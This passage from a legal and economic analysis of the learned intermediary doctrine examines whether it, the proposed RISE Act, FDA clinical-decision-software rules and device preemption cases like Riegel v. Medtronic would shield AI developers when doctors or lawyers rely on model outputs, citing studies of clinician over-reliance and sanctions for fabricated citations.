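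Groban answered that a patient doesn't have to prove that a stronger warning would have changed her doctor's recommendation. She can also win by showing that the doctor would have passed on the warning, and that an objectively prudent person in her position would then have refused the treatment even though the doctor still recommended it. Her own testimony that she would have refused can't settle the question, because she now knows how the treatment turned out. The jury should consider how ill she was, what alternatives remained and how well established the treatment was. Groban conceded that a prudent patient would rarely refuse a last-resort treatment that her doctor thought necessary to save her life, and left it to the federal courts to decide whether Himes's case was an exception.

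Courts outside California may be less favourable to patients. Pharmaceutical Online (2024) reports that most courts treat the patient's own decision as irrelevant. Groban disputes that there is any such consensus, saying that only a few decisions had expressly rejected Himes's argument and that most of those gave no reasons. Boranian (2024), on the defence-side Drug and Device Law blog, objects that the California rule will lead to "outright speculation". A jury does have to imagine a conversation that never took place, but the alternative also relies on a guess, since the doctor has to say what he would have prescribed if he had known more. Some doctors will be reluctant to testify that they would have acted differently.

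The choice of rule can determine whether a maker discloses a risk. Suppose a device has a hidden risk that does $10 million of harm. If doctors knew about it, they would switch 30% of patients to another treatment, and another 10% would reasonably refuse the device once told. Losing those patients would cost the maker $3.5 million in profit. If the maker stays silent, and every injured patient sues and proves the rest of her case, it pays about $3 million under a rule that counts only the doctor's decision and about $4 million under the California rule. Disclosure is then cheaper only under the California rule. If half the injured patients never sue, silence is cheaper under both rules.

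Somatics also said that Fidaleo had never read any of the material it sent him, so a better warning would have made no difference. Groban left that question open. In Cornish's case, the Eighth Circuit had refused to let Sterling blame doctors for not keeping up with the medical literature. But according to a litigation guide that O'Hern quotes, a maker may escape liability if the doctor did not read the warning. If courts accept that defence, makers benefit when doctors don't read warnings, and have less reason to write ones that doctors will notice.

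### When no doctor is really choosing

In some cases, the reasons for letting a manufacturer warn only the doctor clearly don't apply. In *Davis v. Wyeth Laboratories, Inc.* (Merrill, 1968), Glynn Davis contracted polio after taking Wyeth's vaccine at a mass immunization clinic in West Yellowstone, Montana. The court held that Wyeth had a duty to warn the people taking the vaccine, because no doctor at such a clinic weighs the risks and benefits for each patient. This exception doesn't cover every vaccine, and New Jersey's Supreme Court applied the ordinary doctrine to the vaccine against diphtheria, whooping cough and tetanus.

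Massachusetts made an exception for the contraceptive pill in 1985. Its highest court reasoned that women often choose the pill themselves and may discuss it with a doctor only once a year.

*Perez* extended this reasoning to advertising. Norplant was a contraceptive made of six hormone capsules that a doctor placed under the skin of a woman's upper arm. According to the women who sued, Wyeth advertised it on television and in magazines such as *Glamour* and *Cosmopolitan*, praising its convenience without mentioning that removal could be painful and leave scars. In one study they cited, 40% of women had pain during removal. Two lower courts dismissed the claims because Wyeth's duty was to warn doctors.

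New Jersey's Supreme Court reversed, with two justices dissenting. O'Hern reasoned that advertising undercuts the case for the doctrine. Drug companies had spent $1.3 billion on consumer advertising in 1998, so they could hardly claim they couldn't reach patients. Advertisements that encourage patients to ask for a product by name already intrude on the relationship between doctor and patient. Doctors were also short of time. In a 1997 survey of 1,000 patients by the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), only a third said their doctors had told them about their drugs' dangerous side effects.

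The survey is old, but it bears directly on the doctrine's third premise. Doctors often don't pass on a warning even when they can. The patient can then sue the doctor, but only if she finds out there was a warning.

The exception is limited because courts presume that a maker has met its duty to consumers if it followed the FDA's rules on advertising, labelling and warnings. O'Hern called compliance "virtually dispositive" unless the maker deliberately concealed harmful effects or failed to disclose ones it learned of later. The doctor also remains responsible, and a jury can divide the blame between doctor and maker. O'Hern admitted that Norplant was an awkward test case, because a doctor had to implant it. The dissenters objected that New Jersey's legislature had already written the doctrine into the state's product liability statute.

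### West Virginia rejects the doctrine, then adopts it

According to the Federalist Society's *West Virginia Supreme Court Strikes Down Learned Intermediary Rule*, no other jurisdiction followed *Perez* until 2007, when West Virginia's highest court went much further.

Nancy Gellner died suddenly three days after she started taking Propulsid, a drug made by Janssen, a subsidiary of Johnson & Johnson. Her doctor had prescribed it and given her free samples from the company. Her estate sued the doctor and Janssen. Janssen said that it had warned the doctor adequately and that Gellner's other conditions and medicines made the drug unsuitable for her. The doctor planned to show that the warnings were inadequate.

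Davis declined to adopt the doctrine for any prescription drug, advertised or not. She saw no benefit in adopting a doctrine that already had so many exceptions, including those for vaccines, contraceptives and advertised drugs. She reasoned that if makers could warn patients directly in those cases, they could do so in general. Makers also profited from the drugs and knew the most about their dangers. In a separate opinion in *Karl*, Justice Maynard (2007) stressed that under the doctrine, a small-town doctor would stay in the lawsuit while the company that had heavily advertised the drug got out.

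The Federalist Society article criticizing the decision fairly points out that advertising to consumers, the court's main reason for abandoning the doctrine, was not at issue in Gellner's case.

Bexis, another writer on the Drug and Device Law blog, defends the doctrine by arguing that technical warnings are suited to doctors and that patients who hear from both the maker and the doctor may not know whom to believe. This argument is most persuasive for a product like a heart valve, where the patient depends on the surgeon to judge whether the risk is worth taking, and weaker for one that the patient saw on television and asked for. Davis showed that makers can reach patients, but not that patients would understand a technical warning. Even O'Hern allowed that the complexity of the subject might remain a reason for the doctrine.

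The West Virginia Legislature overrode the court with *SB 15* (2016). The Washington Legal Foundation's *West Virginia Legislatively Recognizes the Learned Intermediary Doctrine* (2016) counts West Virginia as the 38th state to adopt the doctrine. Davis had counted only 22 in 2007, looking just at statutes and the decisions of each state's highest court.

The West Virginia Legislature's resulting statute, *Adequate pharmaceutical warnings*, requires a patient with a warning claim to prove that the maker unreasonably failed to warn health-care providers who could have reduced the risk, and that this failure caused her harm. It closely follows the first half of section 6(d) but omits the second half, on warning patients directly. Courts might still add exceptions, because the legislature also said it wanted to "allow the development" of the doctrine. The statute covers only claims about warnings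 and instructions, so it does not affect design or manufacturing claims.

### Does the hospital need its own warning?

Hospitals, rather than doctors, usually buy surgical robots. In *Taylor v. Intuitive Surgical, Inc.*, Justice Owens (2017) had to decide whether a robot's maker must warn the hospital as well as the doctor.

Intuitive Surgical makes the da Vinci System, a robot that a surgeon controls remotely to operate through small incisions. The company required surgeons to perform two operations under supervision. Experts testified that a surgeon becomes confident with the robot only after 150 to 250 operations. Harrison Medical Center, which had bought one of the robots, let surgeons work alone after two supervised operations, while two other hospitals in Washington State required three or four.

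In 2008 Dr. Scott Bildsten removed Fred Taylor's prostate in his first unsupervised operation with Intuitive's surgical robot. Intuitive had advised surgeons to choose patients with a body mass index (BMI) under 30 and no previous lower abdominal surgery, and to tilt them steeply head-down. Taylor had a BMI of 39 and three previous lower abdominal surgeries, and Bildsten did not put him in the recommended position because of his weight. The operation tore Taylor's rectal wall. He was left incontinent and unable to walk without help, and he died about four years later.

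The doctors and the hospital settled. The jury found that Intuitive had not been negligent in warning Bildsten, so Intuitive won. Washington's Supreme Court ordered a new trial because the trial judge should have told the jury that Intuitive had a separate duty to warn the hospital. Owens based this duty on the state's product liability statute, which requires warnings "with the product", and the hospital was the buyer. The learned intermediary doctrine did not help Intuitive because a surgeon is not an intermediary between the maker and the hospital. Hospitals decide which surgeons may use the robot, and they can't set sensible requirements without knowing its risks. Owens compared this to an airline, which needs the aircraft manual even if its pilots have it too.

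The court also held that strict liability, rather than negligence, applies to claims over inadequate warnings for such devices.

Justice Madsen agreed that Intuitive had to warn the hospital but dissented because she thought only the hospital could sue over a failure to do so. Her approach would greatly weaken the maker's incentive to warn hospitals, because a hospital that has settled with a patient may not want a legal fight with the supplier of its surgical robot. If the hospital doesn't sue, the maker pays nothing for failing to warn it.

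Miller (2017), in *Washington Supreme Court Extends Medical-Device Manufacturers' Duty to Warn*, calls the decision an "unwarranted expansion" of Washington law. A law-firm note on JD Supra suggests the decision could apply to any manufacturer that sells through intermediaries. That is possible, but the decision interprets one state's statute, and much of its reasoning depends on the hospital's legal duty to check its surgeons' competence.

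Warning the hospital as well could prevent injuries that a warning to the surgeon can't. A surgeon who is keen to start using a new robot is poorly placed to judge whether two practice operations are enough, but the hospital can insist on ten.

### What the doctrine rewards

A maker that learns of a risk has good reason to tell doctors promptly. An adequate warning ends its failure-to-warn liability to patients treated afterwards. Without one, it can be liable to every patient who can prove that a warning would have mattered. Sterling's letter to doctors came too late to help its defence against Cornish, who had already been harmed.

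The incentive to look for risks in the first place is weaker. As with the European defence for undiscoverable defects, a maker isn't liable for failing to warn of a danger that nobody could have known about. It may even prefer not to look for risks, because once it finds one, it has to warn doctors and may lose sales.

The doctrine does little to encourage warnings that patients can use. Suppose the maker in the earlier example has warned doctors, and a $200,000 plain-language leaflet would prevent another $1 million of harm by helping patients recognize early symptoms. The leaflet would save the maker nothing in damages for failure to warn, because the maker met its duty by warning doctors. The maker might still pay for a leaflet to please its customers or meet a regulator's requirement.

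Makers also have an incentive to warn about too much, because leaving out a risk can lead to a lawsuit, while adding a paragraph to the manual costs almost nothing. A serious danger can then be buried among dozens of trivial ones. Courts can limit this by asking whether doctors would actually notice the warning. The jury in Cornish's case was free to find that an updated product card was not enough.

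Even a clear and specific warning may protect the maker better than the patient. Intuitive told surgeons which patients to avoid, Bildsten operated on one of them anyway, and the jury cleared the company. When Washington's Supreme Court ordered a new trial, it still allowed Intuitive to argue that Bildsten's negligence had broken the link between the company's conduct and the injury. Requiring more supervised operations might have prevented the injury, but it would have made the robot slower and more expensive for hospitals to adopt. Taylor's widow dropped her claim that Intuitive had a duty to train surgeons before the case reached the Supreme Court, so the justices never ruled on it.

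## Would the same protection cover AI used by doctors, lawyers and other professionals?

The learned intermediary doctrine covers prescription drugs and devices, and a general-purpose model is neither. A frontier developer would have to persuade a court to extend the doctrine. It would have to argue that a doctor who consults a model stands between the developer and the patient, as a surgeon does between the maker of an implant and the patient. That argument works only if the developer can describe how the model fails and the doctor can then catch the failures. It also assumes that the patient doesn't use the model herself.

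Most clients who suffer from a lawyer's or accountant's bad advice lose only money, and American courts usually don't allow product liability claims for purely financial losses (the economic loss rule), even where the doctrine doesn't apply. Extending the doctrine would therefore matter most in medicine and in other work, such as engineering, where a mistake can injure someone.

### Can a developer describe how a model fails?

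Intuitive Surgical could tell surgeons which patients to avoid, but the developer of a general-purpose model can rarely be so specific, because nobody has a list of the questions the model will get wrong. In *First, do NOHARM*, Wu, Nateghi Haredasht and colleagues (2025) tested AI systems on 100 cases in which a doctor had asked a specialist for advice, plus 1,000 variants with changes to details that should not have affected the recommendations. Every model did worse on the variants. A developer can warn that irrelevant details sometimes mislead its model, but a doctor can't tell from that warning whether the record in front of her contains a detail that will.

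Following a model's advice directly could have caused severe harm in 2.9% to 24.6% of cases, depending on the model, compared with 37% if nothing had been done for the patient. In more than 80% of the severe errors, the model left out something the patient needed. Doctors may find these omissions especially hard to catch, because everything the model did write can be correct.

Under the rule in *Himes*, a maker doesn't have to warn about risks that doctors already know. Doctors know that AI models make mistakes, so a general warning about mistakes does little for patients and probably little for the developer in court. A useful warning would name a specific weakness, such as a model's tendency to miss drug interactions in patients with kidney disease. The developer will learn of such a weakness only if it tests for it. California's strict liability rule gives the developer some reason to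 test, since it also covers risks the developer could have discovered.

The warning also has to reach the doctor. A doctor who uses a hospital's app may not know which company's model it runs on, or that the app company switched models last month.

### Do doctors catch wrong answers?

In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance*, Chanda, Wies and colleagues (2026) gave 46 dermatology physicians 16 multiple-choice questions each. The doctors first answered alone. They then saw an AI system's answer with the sources it cited, judged whether the sources supported it, and could change their own answer. Their accuracy rose from 70.8% to 82.6%. They corrected 110 wrong answers and replaced 23 right answers with wrong ones.

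Doctors were most vulnerable to wrong answers that looked well sourced. When the doctor was right and the system was wrong, doctors kept their own answer 23 times out of 25 if they saw no support for the system's answer in the sources, but only 8 times out of 23 if they thought a source supported it. These numbers are small, and the researchers didn't assign good-looking sources at random, so the well-sourced errors may have come on harder questions. Still, reading the sources is what a careful professional should do, and in these cases it didn't protect the patient.

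Experience only partly protects professionals from being misled by AI. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, describes an experiment in which 27 radiologists read 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were all correct, to build trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Wrong suggestions reduced accuracy from 79.7% to 19.8% among inexperienced readers and from 82.3% to 45.5% among very experienced ones. No hospital would knowingly buy a tool that was wrong so often, so the figures don't carry over directly to real practice.

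Explanations of AI advice don't reliably solve the problem. *AI Consilium* (2026) cites a randomized study in which biased AI advice made clinicians less accurate, even when the advice came with visual explanations. According to *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, people also defer to AI more as its answers become harder to check.

The best evidence on the other side comes from cardiology. In the randomized trial behind *A large language model for complex cardiology care*, general cardiologists reported that 6.5% of responses from AMIE, a medical AI system, contained clinically significant hallucinations. Cardiologists working with the system usually spotted them, and the combination made fewer errors overall. But the 6.5% figure is based on the cardiologists' reports, so it excludes any hallucinations they missed.

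Most of the randomized evidence also comes from written cases, according to *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*. A doctor with a waiting room full of patients will probably check less carefully than one in an experiment.

### Lawyers who don't check

Lawyers can more easily catch at least one common AI error, the invented court decision. They can check a legal database in a few minutes to see whether a decision exists, though many haven't done so.

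In June 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan fined two lawyers and their firm $5,000 in *Mata v. Avianca* over a brief that cited decisions ChatGPT had invented. One lawyer had asked ChatGPT whether a case was real and believed it when it said yes. In May 2025 a special master in *Lacey v. State Farm*, a California insurance case, ordered two law firms to pay about $31,000. The invented authorities in their brief had persuaded or at least interested him until he looked them up. That September a California appeals court fined a lawyer $10,000 in *Noland v. Land of the Free*, where 21 of the 23 case quotations in the opening brief were fabricated. The court refused to award any money to the opposing lawyers because they hadn't noticed the fabrications either.

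Damien Charlotin, a legal researcher in Paris, had catalogued hundreds of such decisions worldwide by the end of 2025, many of them involving people who represented themselves. The catalogue can't show how often lawyers miss an invented case, because nobody counts the ones that lawyers caught or that no one noticed. But it does show that many errors still reach court even though the risk is well known, checking is easy and mistakes can lead to public embarrassment.

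It makes sense to leave the loss from invented citations with the lawyer, who can prevent it with very little effort. A developer could also prevent many of these errors by connecting its model to a database of real cases, but it has less reason to do so if lawyers bear all the losses. The argument for blaming the lawyer is weaker when the case is real but doesn't support the point, because the lawyer has to read the case closely to find that out.

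### What is a check worth when the model knows more?

Early trials suggested that doctors add less to a model's answers than the doctrine assumes. *Perspectives on the Limits and Clinical Alignment of Medical AI* describes a 2024 trial in which 50 physicians worked through written cases. Those with access to a language model scored 76% and those without scored 74%, a difference that could have been due to chance. The model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

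Models have improved since then, but the gap remains. In a randomized study of 101 American physicians, Wu and colleagues found that doctors did better with GPT-5.4, a 2026 OpenAI model, than without AI. They still scored lower than many AI systems working alone. The doctors often left out the model's valuable recommendations. If they had included these, the combined answers would have scored higher than both the doctors' actual answers and the model's. So doctors know things that the model misses, but they reject good advice as well as accepting bad advice.

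The gap can be much wider on difficult diagnoses. In October 2026 Microsoft published a study in *Science* of MAI-DxO, the diagnostic system it announced in *Building Medical Superintelligence* (2026). The system could ask for more information and order tests in simulated cases. According to EconoTimes' *Microsoft AI Diagnostic System Scores 83% on Complex Case Benchmark* (2026), it correctly diagnosed 83% of 304 very hard cases from the *New England Journal of Medicine*. Physicians correctly diagnosed 36% with textbooks and online references, and 22% without. On more typical emergency cases, the system scored 80% and the physicians 47%.

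Suppose the doctor's mistakes on the hard cases are unrelated to the system's. Out of 100 cases, the system gets 17 wrong, and the doctor would get about 6 of those right. In another 53, the system is right and the doctor is wrong. A doctor who always preferred her own diagnosis would fix about 6 errors and introduce 53. Unless she can tell which 6 disagreements she is right about, her patients would do better if she accepted the system's answer. Real mistakes probably overlap more, because some cases are hard for everyone, in which case she could fix even fewer.

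This understates what a doctor can do. Recognizing a bad answer is often easier than producing a good one, and Microsoft compared its system with individual doctors rather than teams of specialists. The cases were also simulations. A doctor treating a real patient may know that the record is wrong, that the patient has stopped taking her pills or that she would refuse surgery. A doctor's check is probably most useful for facts the model doesn't have, and least useful as a second opinion on a difficult diagnosis.

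A court could take account of this difference without a new rule. Section 6(d) of the *Restatement (Third)* lets a maker rely on doctors who are in a position to reduce the risk. If the developer tells a doctor to check the patient's medication list, she can reduce the risk that the model relies on an outdated one. She can do little about a subtle reasoning error that the best specialists would also miss. For that kind of error, section 6(d) would require a warning to the patient, who can do even less about it. The only effective precaution is a better model, which a patient can seek through a design claim, and the device doctrine does not restrict those claims.

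### When the patient asks the model too

Patients can normally get a prescription drug or an implant only through a doctor, but anyone can use a chatbot directly. In the hospital study Microsoft plans next, patients will interact with MAI-DxO themselves, and researchers will compare its assessments with physicians'.

Patients' direct use of a chatbot weakens the developer's claim to the doctrine, as advertising did in *Perez*, because a developer whose chatbot answers patients every day can also warn them. Direct use can also make the doctor's check less independent. A patient may arrive with a diagnosis from a chatbot, and the doctor may then ask an app that runs on the same model. The two answers will often agree, which will look like confirmation even if both are wrong.

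### The RISE Act

In June 2025 Senator Cynthia Lummis, a Wyoming Republican, introduced the *Responsible Innovation and Safe Expertise Act of 2025*, or RISE Act (S. 2081), which would protect AI developers much more broadly than the device doctrine protects device makers. If a "learned professional" used an AI product in serving a client, the developer would be immune from civil liability for the product's errors. In return, the developer would have to publish information about the product.

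A learned professional must have specialized training, hold a licence or similar authorization from a government body, and owe clients a duty of care under professional standards. The definition also requires independent judgment in the use of tools, including AI. A patient's lawyer could argue that a doctor who copied the model's answer used no judgment, and that the developer therefore has no immunity. A court might equally read the requirement as describing the medical profession in general rather than a particular doctor's conduct.

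The bill's definition of a developer includes anyone who modifies an AI product or sells one under their own name, so it would cover the app company as well as the company that trained the model. A hospital that adapted a model for its own wards might qualify too.

The definition of an error is just as broad. It covers answers that are false, fabricated or incomplete in a way that a reasonable developer could foresee would cause harm, which are the failures negligence law expects a developer to prevent. The text also doesn't limit the immunity to claims by the professional's client. If an engineer relied on a model's faulty calculation and a bridge collapsed, the drivers on it would apparently lose their claims against the developer too.

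To qualify, a developer must publish two documents before it deploys the product, and keep them up to date:

- The model card describes the sources of the training data, the tests and their results, the intended uses, the limitations and the safeguards. It must follow industry standards and be at least as rigorous as those of the developer's peers. This requirement becomes stricter if leading developers publish more, and stays weak if they all publish little.
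- The model specification contains the instructions that shape the product's behaviour. These include the system prompt (hidden text that the model receives before the user's question), any guiding document used in training, and the guidance for people who rate the model's answers.

The developer may redact the specification only to protect trade secrets unrelated to safety, and it must justify each redaction in writing at the time. The bill doesn't appoint anyone to review these justifications. A court would probably consider them only after an injury, when a patient challenged the developer's immunity.

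The developer must also give professionals clear documentation of the product's known limitations, its failure modes and the fields in which it is appropriate to use. None of these conditions sets a minimum level of safety, so a developer that discloses a high error rate can still be immune. A developer that tests less also has fewer "known" limitations to disclose, although its model card would at least show how little it had tested.

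When a developer releases a new version or discovers a new and material failure, it has 30 days to update the documents. If it misses this deadline, it loses its immunity only if the failure to update causes harm after the deadline. VentureBeat's *Senator's RISE Act would require AI developers to list training data* reported the loss of immunity without this condition. A patient could also argue that a late developer broke the separate duty to maintain the documents continuously. If the developer has known for 29 days that its model recommends a dangerous dose, it is still immune for injuries in that time, unless a court finds that it was reckless.

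The main exceptions are recklessness and wilful misconduct. Recklessness usually means ignoring a known serious risk, so a developer that only failed to take reasonable care would keep its immunity. The bill overrides state law wherever the immunity applies, but it doesn't block state claims over fraud, knowing misrepresentation, or the use of a product outside professional work. The family of the woman with epilepsy could still sue, because she allegedly took her schedule directly from ChatGPT.

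The table compares the bill with the device doctrine, for a developer that meets the conditions and isn't reckless.

| Patient's claim | Device maker that adequately warned the doctor | Developer under the RISE Act |
|---|---|---|
| Failure to warn | Usually blocked | Blocked |
| Design defect | Can proceed | Blocked |
| Manufacturing defect, or its AI equivalent | Can proceed | Blocked |
| Careless testing | Can proceed | Blocked |
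| Fraud | Can proceed | Can proceed |

The bill has made little progress. On August 3, 2026, Steptoe's *Federal Artificial Intelligence Legislative Tracker* (2026) still listed it as introduced, with Lummis as the only sponsor. Its planned starting date, December 1, 2025, has passed. It will lapse if it doesn't become law before the current Congress ends in early January 2027, and since Lummis didn't run for re-election, someone else would have to revive it. The AI LEAD Act, which would make it easier to sue developers, had also not moved past introduction by August.

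### Would professionals pay for a safer model?

Suppose a legal rule moves 60% of the loss from the developer of the medical model to doctors and hospitals, leaving the developer liable for 40%. As before, the developer then drops its $2 million testing programme under strict liability but keeps it under negligence. The RISE Act would reduce the developer's share to nearly zero for professional uses, and a developer with no liability has no legal reason to test under either rule.

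But someone still bears the loss. If doctors and hospitals pay 60% of it, testing cuts their expected damages from $6 million to $3.6 million. Buyers who understood this would pay up to $2.4 million more for the tested model, or demand an equally large discount on the untested one. The developer needs only $0.4 million more to make testing worthwhile. The table shows how this changes under different liability rules, assuming the developer is strictly liable for whatever share it still bears.

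| Who pays for the harm | Testing saves the developer | Testing saves professionals | Extra the developer needs to earn |
|---|---|---|---|
| Developer pays all | $4 million | Nothing | Nothing |
| Developer 40%, professionals 60% | $1.6 million | $2.4 million | $0.4 million |
| Developer immune, professionals pay all | Nothing | $4 million | $2 million |
| Developer immune, professionals pay 40% | Nothing | $1.6 million | $2 million |

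In the second row, testing continues if buyers recognize at least a sixth of what it saves them, and in the third, if they recognize at least half. In the last row, testing saves buyers less than it costs, so even perfectly informed buyers wouldn't pay for it on liability grounds alone.

The last row is probably closest to the RISE Act. The bill takes liability away from developers and leaves professionals liable only under ordinary malpractice law. If a careful doctor follows a wrong answer that any good doctor would have accepted, she isn't negligent and the developer is immune, so the patient bears the loss. As models improve, following them will more often count as reasonable care, and less of the loss will fall on anyone who buys them.

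Lummis's case for the bill relies on professionals being able to choose well. Her office stresses in *Lummis Introduces AI Legislation to Foster Development & Strengthen Professional Responsibility* (2025) that they would keep their legal duty to verify a system's outputs and stand behind their advice. Public model cards would help them pick a system. Doctors also care about their patients and reputations, not just lawsuits, so they might pay for safety even in the last row. Large hospital groups can employ experts to compare products, and malpractice insurers could charge more to doctors who use unreliable ones. Tsoy's theoretical market shows that a safer model can earn higher fees when buyers bear the costs of accidents.

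Better information is also becoming available. Wu and colleagues publish a leaderboard that ranks AI systems on their cases, and the gap between the best and the worst is large enough for a hospital to rule some out. But they found no statistically significant differences among the four clinical tools they tested, so the leaderboard wouldn't help a buyer much in choosing among those four.

Many doctors also choose their own tools. When doctors in the randomized study could use any tool they liked, only some of their choices were associated with better performance. A single hospital has little reason to investigate for itself. If 60 hospitals split the $2.4 million saving in the second row equally, each gains $40,000, which wouldn't pay for much expert testing.

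Informed buyers can restore part of developers' incentive to make their products safe, mainly where large institutions buy a product for a narrow purpose, good public tests exist, and the developer still bears some of the loss. They are a poor substitute for liability when a doctor in a small practice consults a general chatbot. A hospital with enough bargaining power could also require the developer by contract to cover the hospital's losses.

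### Software whose reasoning a doctor can review

Congress has already used the doctor's ability to check software as a reason to exempt it from regulation. The 21st Century Cures Act of 2016 excludes some software that helps doctors make decisions from the legal definition of a medical device, so its maker doesn't need the FDA's permission to sell it. The FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), a guidance document dated January 29, 2026 that isn't legally binding, explains the four conditions:

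1. The software doesn't analyse medical images, or signals such as a heart tracing.
2. It works from medical information, such as a patient's symptoms, her test results or clinical guidelines.
3. It gives recommendations to a health-care professional and doesn't replace or direct the professional's judgment.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis for each recommendation, so that she doesn't rely primarily on the software.

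Small changes to a product can affect whether the FDA regulates it as a device. The FDA doesn't intend to enforce its device rules against software that suggests an antibiotic from a patient's symptoms, recent hospital stays and past antibiotic use. If the software also analyses spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it remains a regulated device. Software that makes recommendations to patients rather than professionals also remains a regulated device.

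For the fourth condition, the FDA recommends a plain-language account of how the maker developed and tested the software, and of the data it used. The software should also show the relevant facts about the patient and flag any that are missing. The FDA recognizes that people tend to rely too much on automated suggestions, especially in a hurry. It doesn't exempt software for urgent decisions under this condition, because the doctor wouldn't have time to review the basis for a suggestion. The National Law Review notes that the 2026 guidance removed most of the language that had automatically disqualified such software under the third condition, which leaves some doubt about when software for urgent decisions is exempt.

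An AI app that links every recommendation to medical literature could plausibly meet these conditions. But the legal test depends on what the maker intends the software to let doctors do, not on whether doctors actually catch its errors. The system Chanda and colleagues tested displayed its sources, which made its wrong answers more persuasive when a source seemed to support them. A language model can also produce a convincing explanation that has little to do with how it arrived at its answer, so a doctor who reviews the explanation may not be reviewing the answer's real basis.

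The exemption removes the FDA's review but leaves state injury law in place, so patients can still sue the maker. The RISE Act would remove much of that law without requiring any review. A maker that stays outside the FDA's rules can sell its software sooner, but has no federal approval to use as a defence when a patient sues.

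## When does regulatory approval block lawsuits over a device?

Premarket approval (PMA), the FDA's strictest review, blocks most injury claims over a medical device, while 510(k) clearance, the lighter review that most devices get, blocks few. This effect, called preemption, can protect a maker more than the rules on defects and warnings do, because it can end a case before anyone asks whether the device was defective or what the doctor knew.

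### The Dalkon Shield and the 1976 law

Until 1976 the federal government reviewed new drugs before sale but left new devices largely to the states. California began requiring approval of new devices in 1970, and other states had their own rules. The Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device placed in the womb, helped bring about federal review. About 2.2 million American women used it between 1970 and 1974, according to the opinions in *Riegel v. Medtronic* (2008). A congressional report linked it to 16 deaths and 25 miscarriages by mid-1975, and by early 1976 it had led to more than 500 lawsuits.

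Congress responded with the Medical Device Amendments of 1976, which sort devices into three classes by risk:

- Class I includes elastic bandages and examination gloves. Their makers must follow general rules, such as those on labelling.
- Class II includes powered wheelchairs and surgical drapes. The FDA can add special controls, such as performance standards.
- Class III includes replacement heart valves and pacemakers. A new Class III device normally needs PMA.

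For PMA, the maker submits its studies, design, manufacturing methods and proposed label. The FDA weighs the likely benefits against the risks and approves the device only if it finds a "reasonable assurance" of safety and effectiveness. The maker then needs the FDA's permission for changes that affect safety, though it can introduce some safety improvements while the FDA is still reviewing them. It must also report deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions.

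To get 510(k) clearance, a maker only has to show that its device is substantially equivalent to one already on the market. Congress had let older devices stay on sale without approval, and 510(k) let new competitors enter the market on similar terms. In the 1990s the FDA spent an average of 1,200 hours reviewing a premarket approval (PMA) application and about 20 hours reviewing a 510(k) submission. In 2005 it cleared 3,148 devices through 510(k) and approved 32 through PMA.

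### From *Lohr* to *Riegel*

The 1976 law also contains a preemption clause, section 360k(a), which bars states from imposing on a device "any requirement" that is "different from, or in addition to" the federal requirements and that relates to safety or effectiveness. The clause clearly stops a state from running its own approval scheme, as California did. It was less clear whether it also stops a patient from suing under ordinary injury law.

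Lora Lohr sued Medtronic after her pacemaker failed. In *Medtronic v. Lohr* (1996), the Supreme Court let all her claims proceed, even though the FDA had cleared the pacemaker through its 510(k) process. The FDA had checked only that the device resembled an older one. It had never formally reviewed the pacemaker's safety, so her lawsuit couldn't conflict with an FDA conclusion about safety.

In *Buckman v. Plaintiffs' Legal Committee* (2001), patients alleged that a consultant had lied to the FDA while helping a manufacturer get its bone screws onto the market. The Court barred the claim because the FDA has its own powers to punish fraud and must decide how to use them. It also worried that companies afraid of such suits would send the agency large amounts of paperwork it didn't want. So the FDA and federal prosecutors may act against a manufacturer that hides evidence to win approval, but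 patients can't sue it for deceiving the agency.

The Court considered PMA devices in *Riegel*. In 1996 Charles Riegel's doctor used a Medtronic balloon catheter to widen a badly calcified artery. The label advised against using it in such arteries and set a pressure limit of eight atmospheres. The doctor inflated the balloon to ten atmospheres, and it burst on the fifth inflation. Riegel needed emergency bypass surgery.

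Charles Riegel and his wife sued Medtronic over the catheter's design, label and manufacture, and lost in the Supreme Court by eight votes to one. Justice Scalia reasoned that premarket approval (PMA), unlike 510(k) clearance, is a safety review of a specific device, and that the maker must then build the device almost exactly as approved. He also reasoned that state injury law imposes requirements, because a maker held liable has broken a legal duty. A New York jury that demanded a safer catheter would therefore be adding to the FDA's requirements, which federal law bars states from doing.

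Justice Stevens agreed only because of the clause's wording, since he found no evidence that Congress had meant to stop injury suits. Justice Ginsburg, the lone dissenter, argued that Congress had written the clause to deal with state approval schemes like California's, and that it knew about the Dalkon Shield suits but gave no sign of wanting to end them. She added that the FDA reviews new drugs at least as rigorously as PMA devices, yet most courts let patients sue drug makers. The following year, in *Wyeth v. Levine*, the Court allowed such a suit over a drug's label. Congress has written no similar clause for prescription drugs, so patients can often sue over injuries from an approved drug when they couldn't sue over similar injuries from an approved implant.

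### The narrow room for parallel claims

After these cases, a court asks up to three questions about a patient's claim:

1. Has the FDA set requirements for this particular device? PMA counts, but 510(k) clearance by itself doesn't. If there are none, section 360k(a) doesn't block the claim.
2. Would the claim require the maker to do something different from those requirements, or something more? If so, section 360k(a) blocks it.
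3. If the maker broke a federal requirement, did it also break a duty that state law imposes independently? If not, *Buckman* blocks the claim, because only the federal government can enforce the FDA's rules.

A parallel claim enforces a state duty identical to a federal one, so regulatory approval does not block it. Suppose the FDA approved a device with welds made at 400 degrees, and the maker welded at 300 to save money. A patient injured by a weak weld could sue for careless manufacture, because state law requires makers to take care and she would be holding the maker only to the process the FDA approved.

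Richard Stengel's claim survived, at least for a while. He received a Medtronic pain pump in 2000, and in 2005 it left him permanently paraplegic. According to his complaint, Medtronic had learned of the danger after approval and failed to report it to the FDA. The agency found out when it inspected a Medtronic site in late 2006 and early 2007, and Medtronic recalled the device in 2008. In *Stengel v. Medtronic, Inc* (Judges Fletcher and Watford, 2013), a federal appeals court let the claim go ahead because federal law required Medtronic to report the danger and the court believed Arizona's ordinary duty to warn required the same. Watford added that Stengel would still have to prove that a report to the FDA would have reached his doctors in time.

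The Arizona Supreme Court later disagreed with *Stengel* about Arizona law in another pain-pump case, *Conklin v. Medtronic* (2018). It held that state law requires a maker to warn patients or their doctors, but not the FDA. The duty to report to the FDA was therefore purely federal, and *Buckman* blocked the claim. Pigott and Tabura (2019), in their commentary *Conklin v. Medtronic, Inc*, conclude that the decision "effectively invalidated" *Stengel*. Courts in some other states still allow these claims, so whether a patient can sue over a hidden danger may depend on where she lives.

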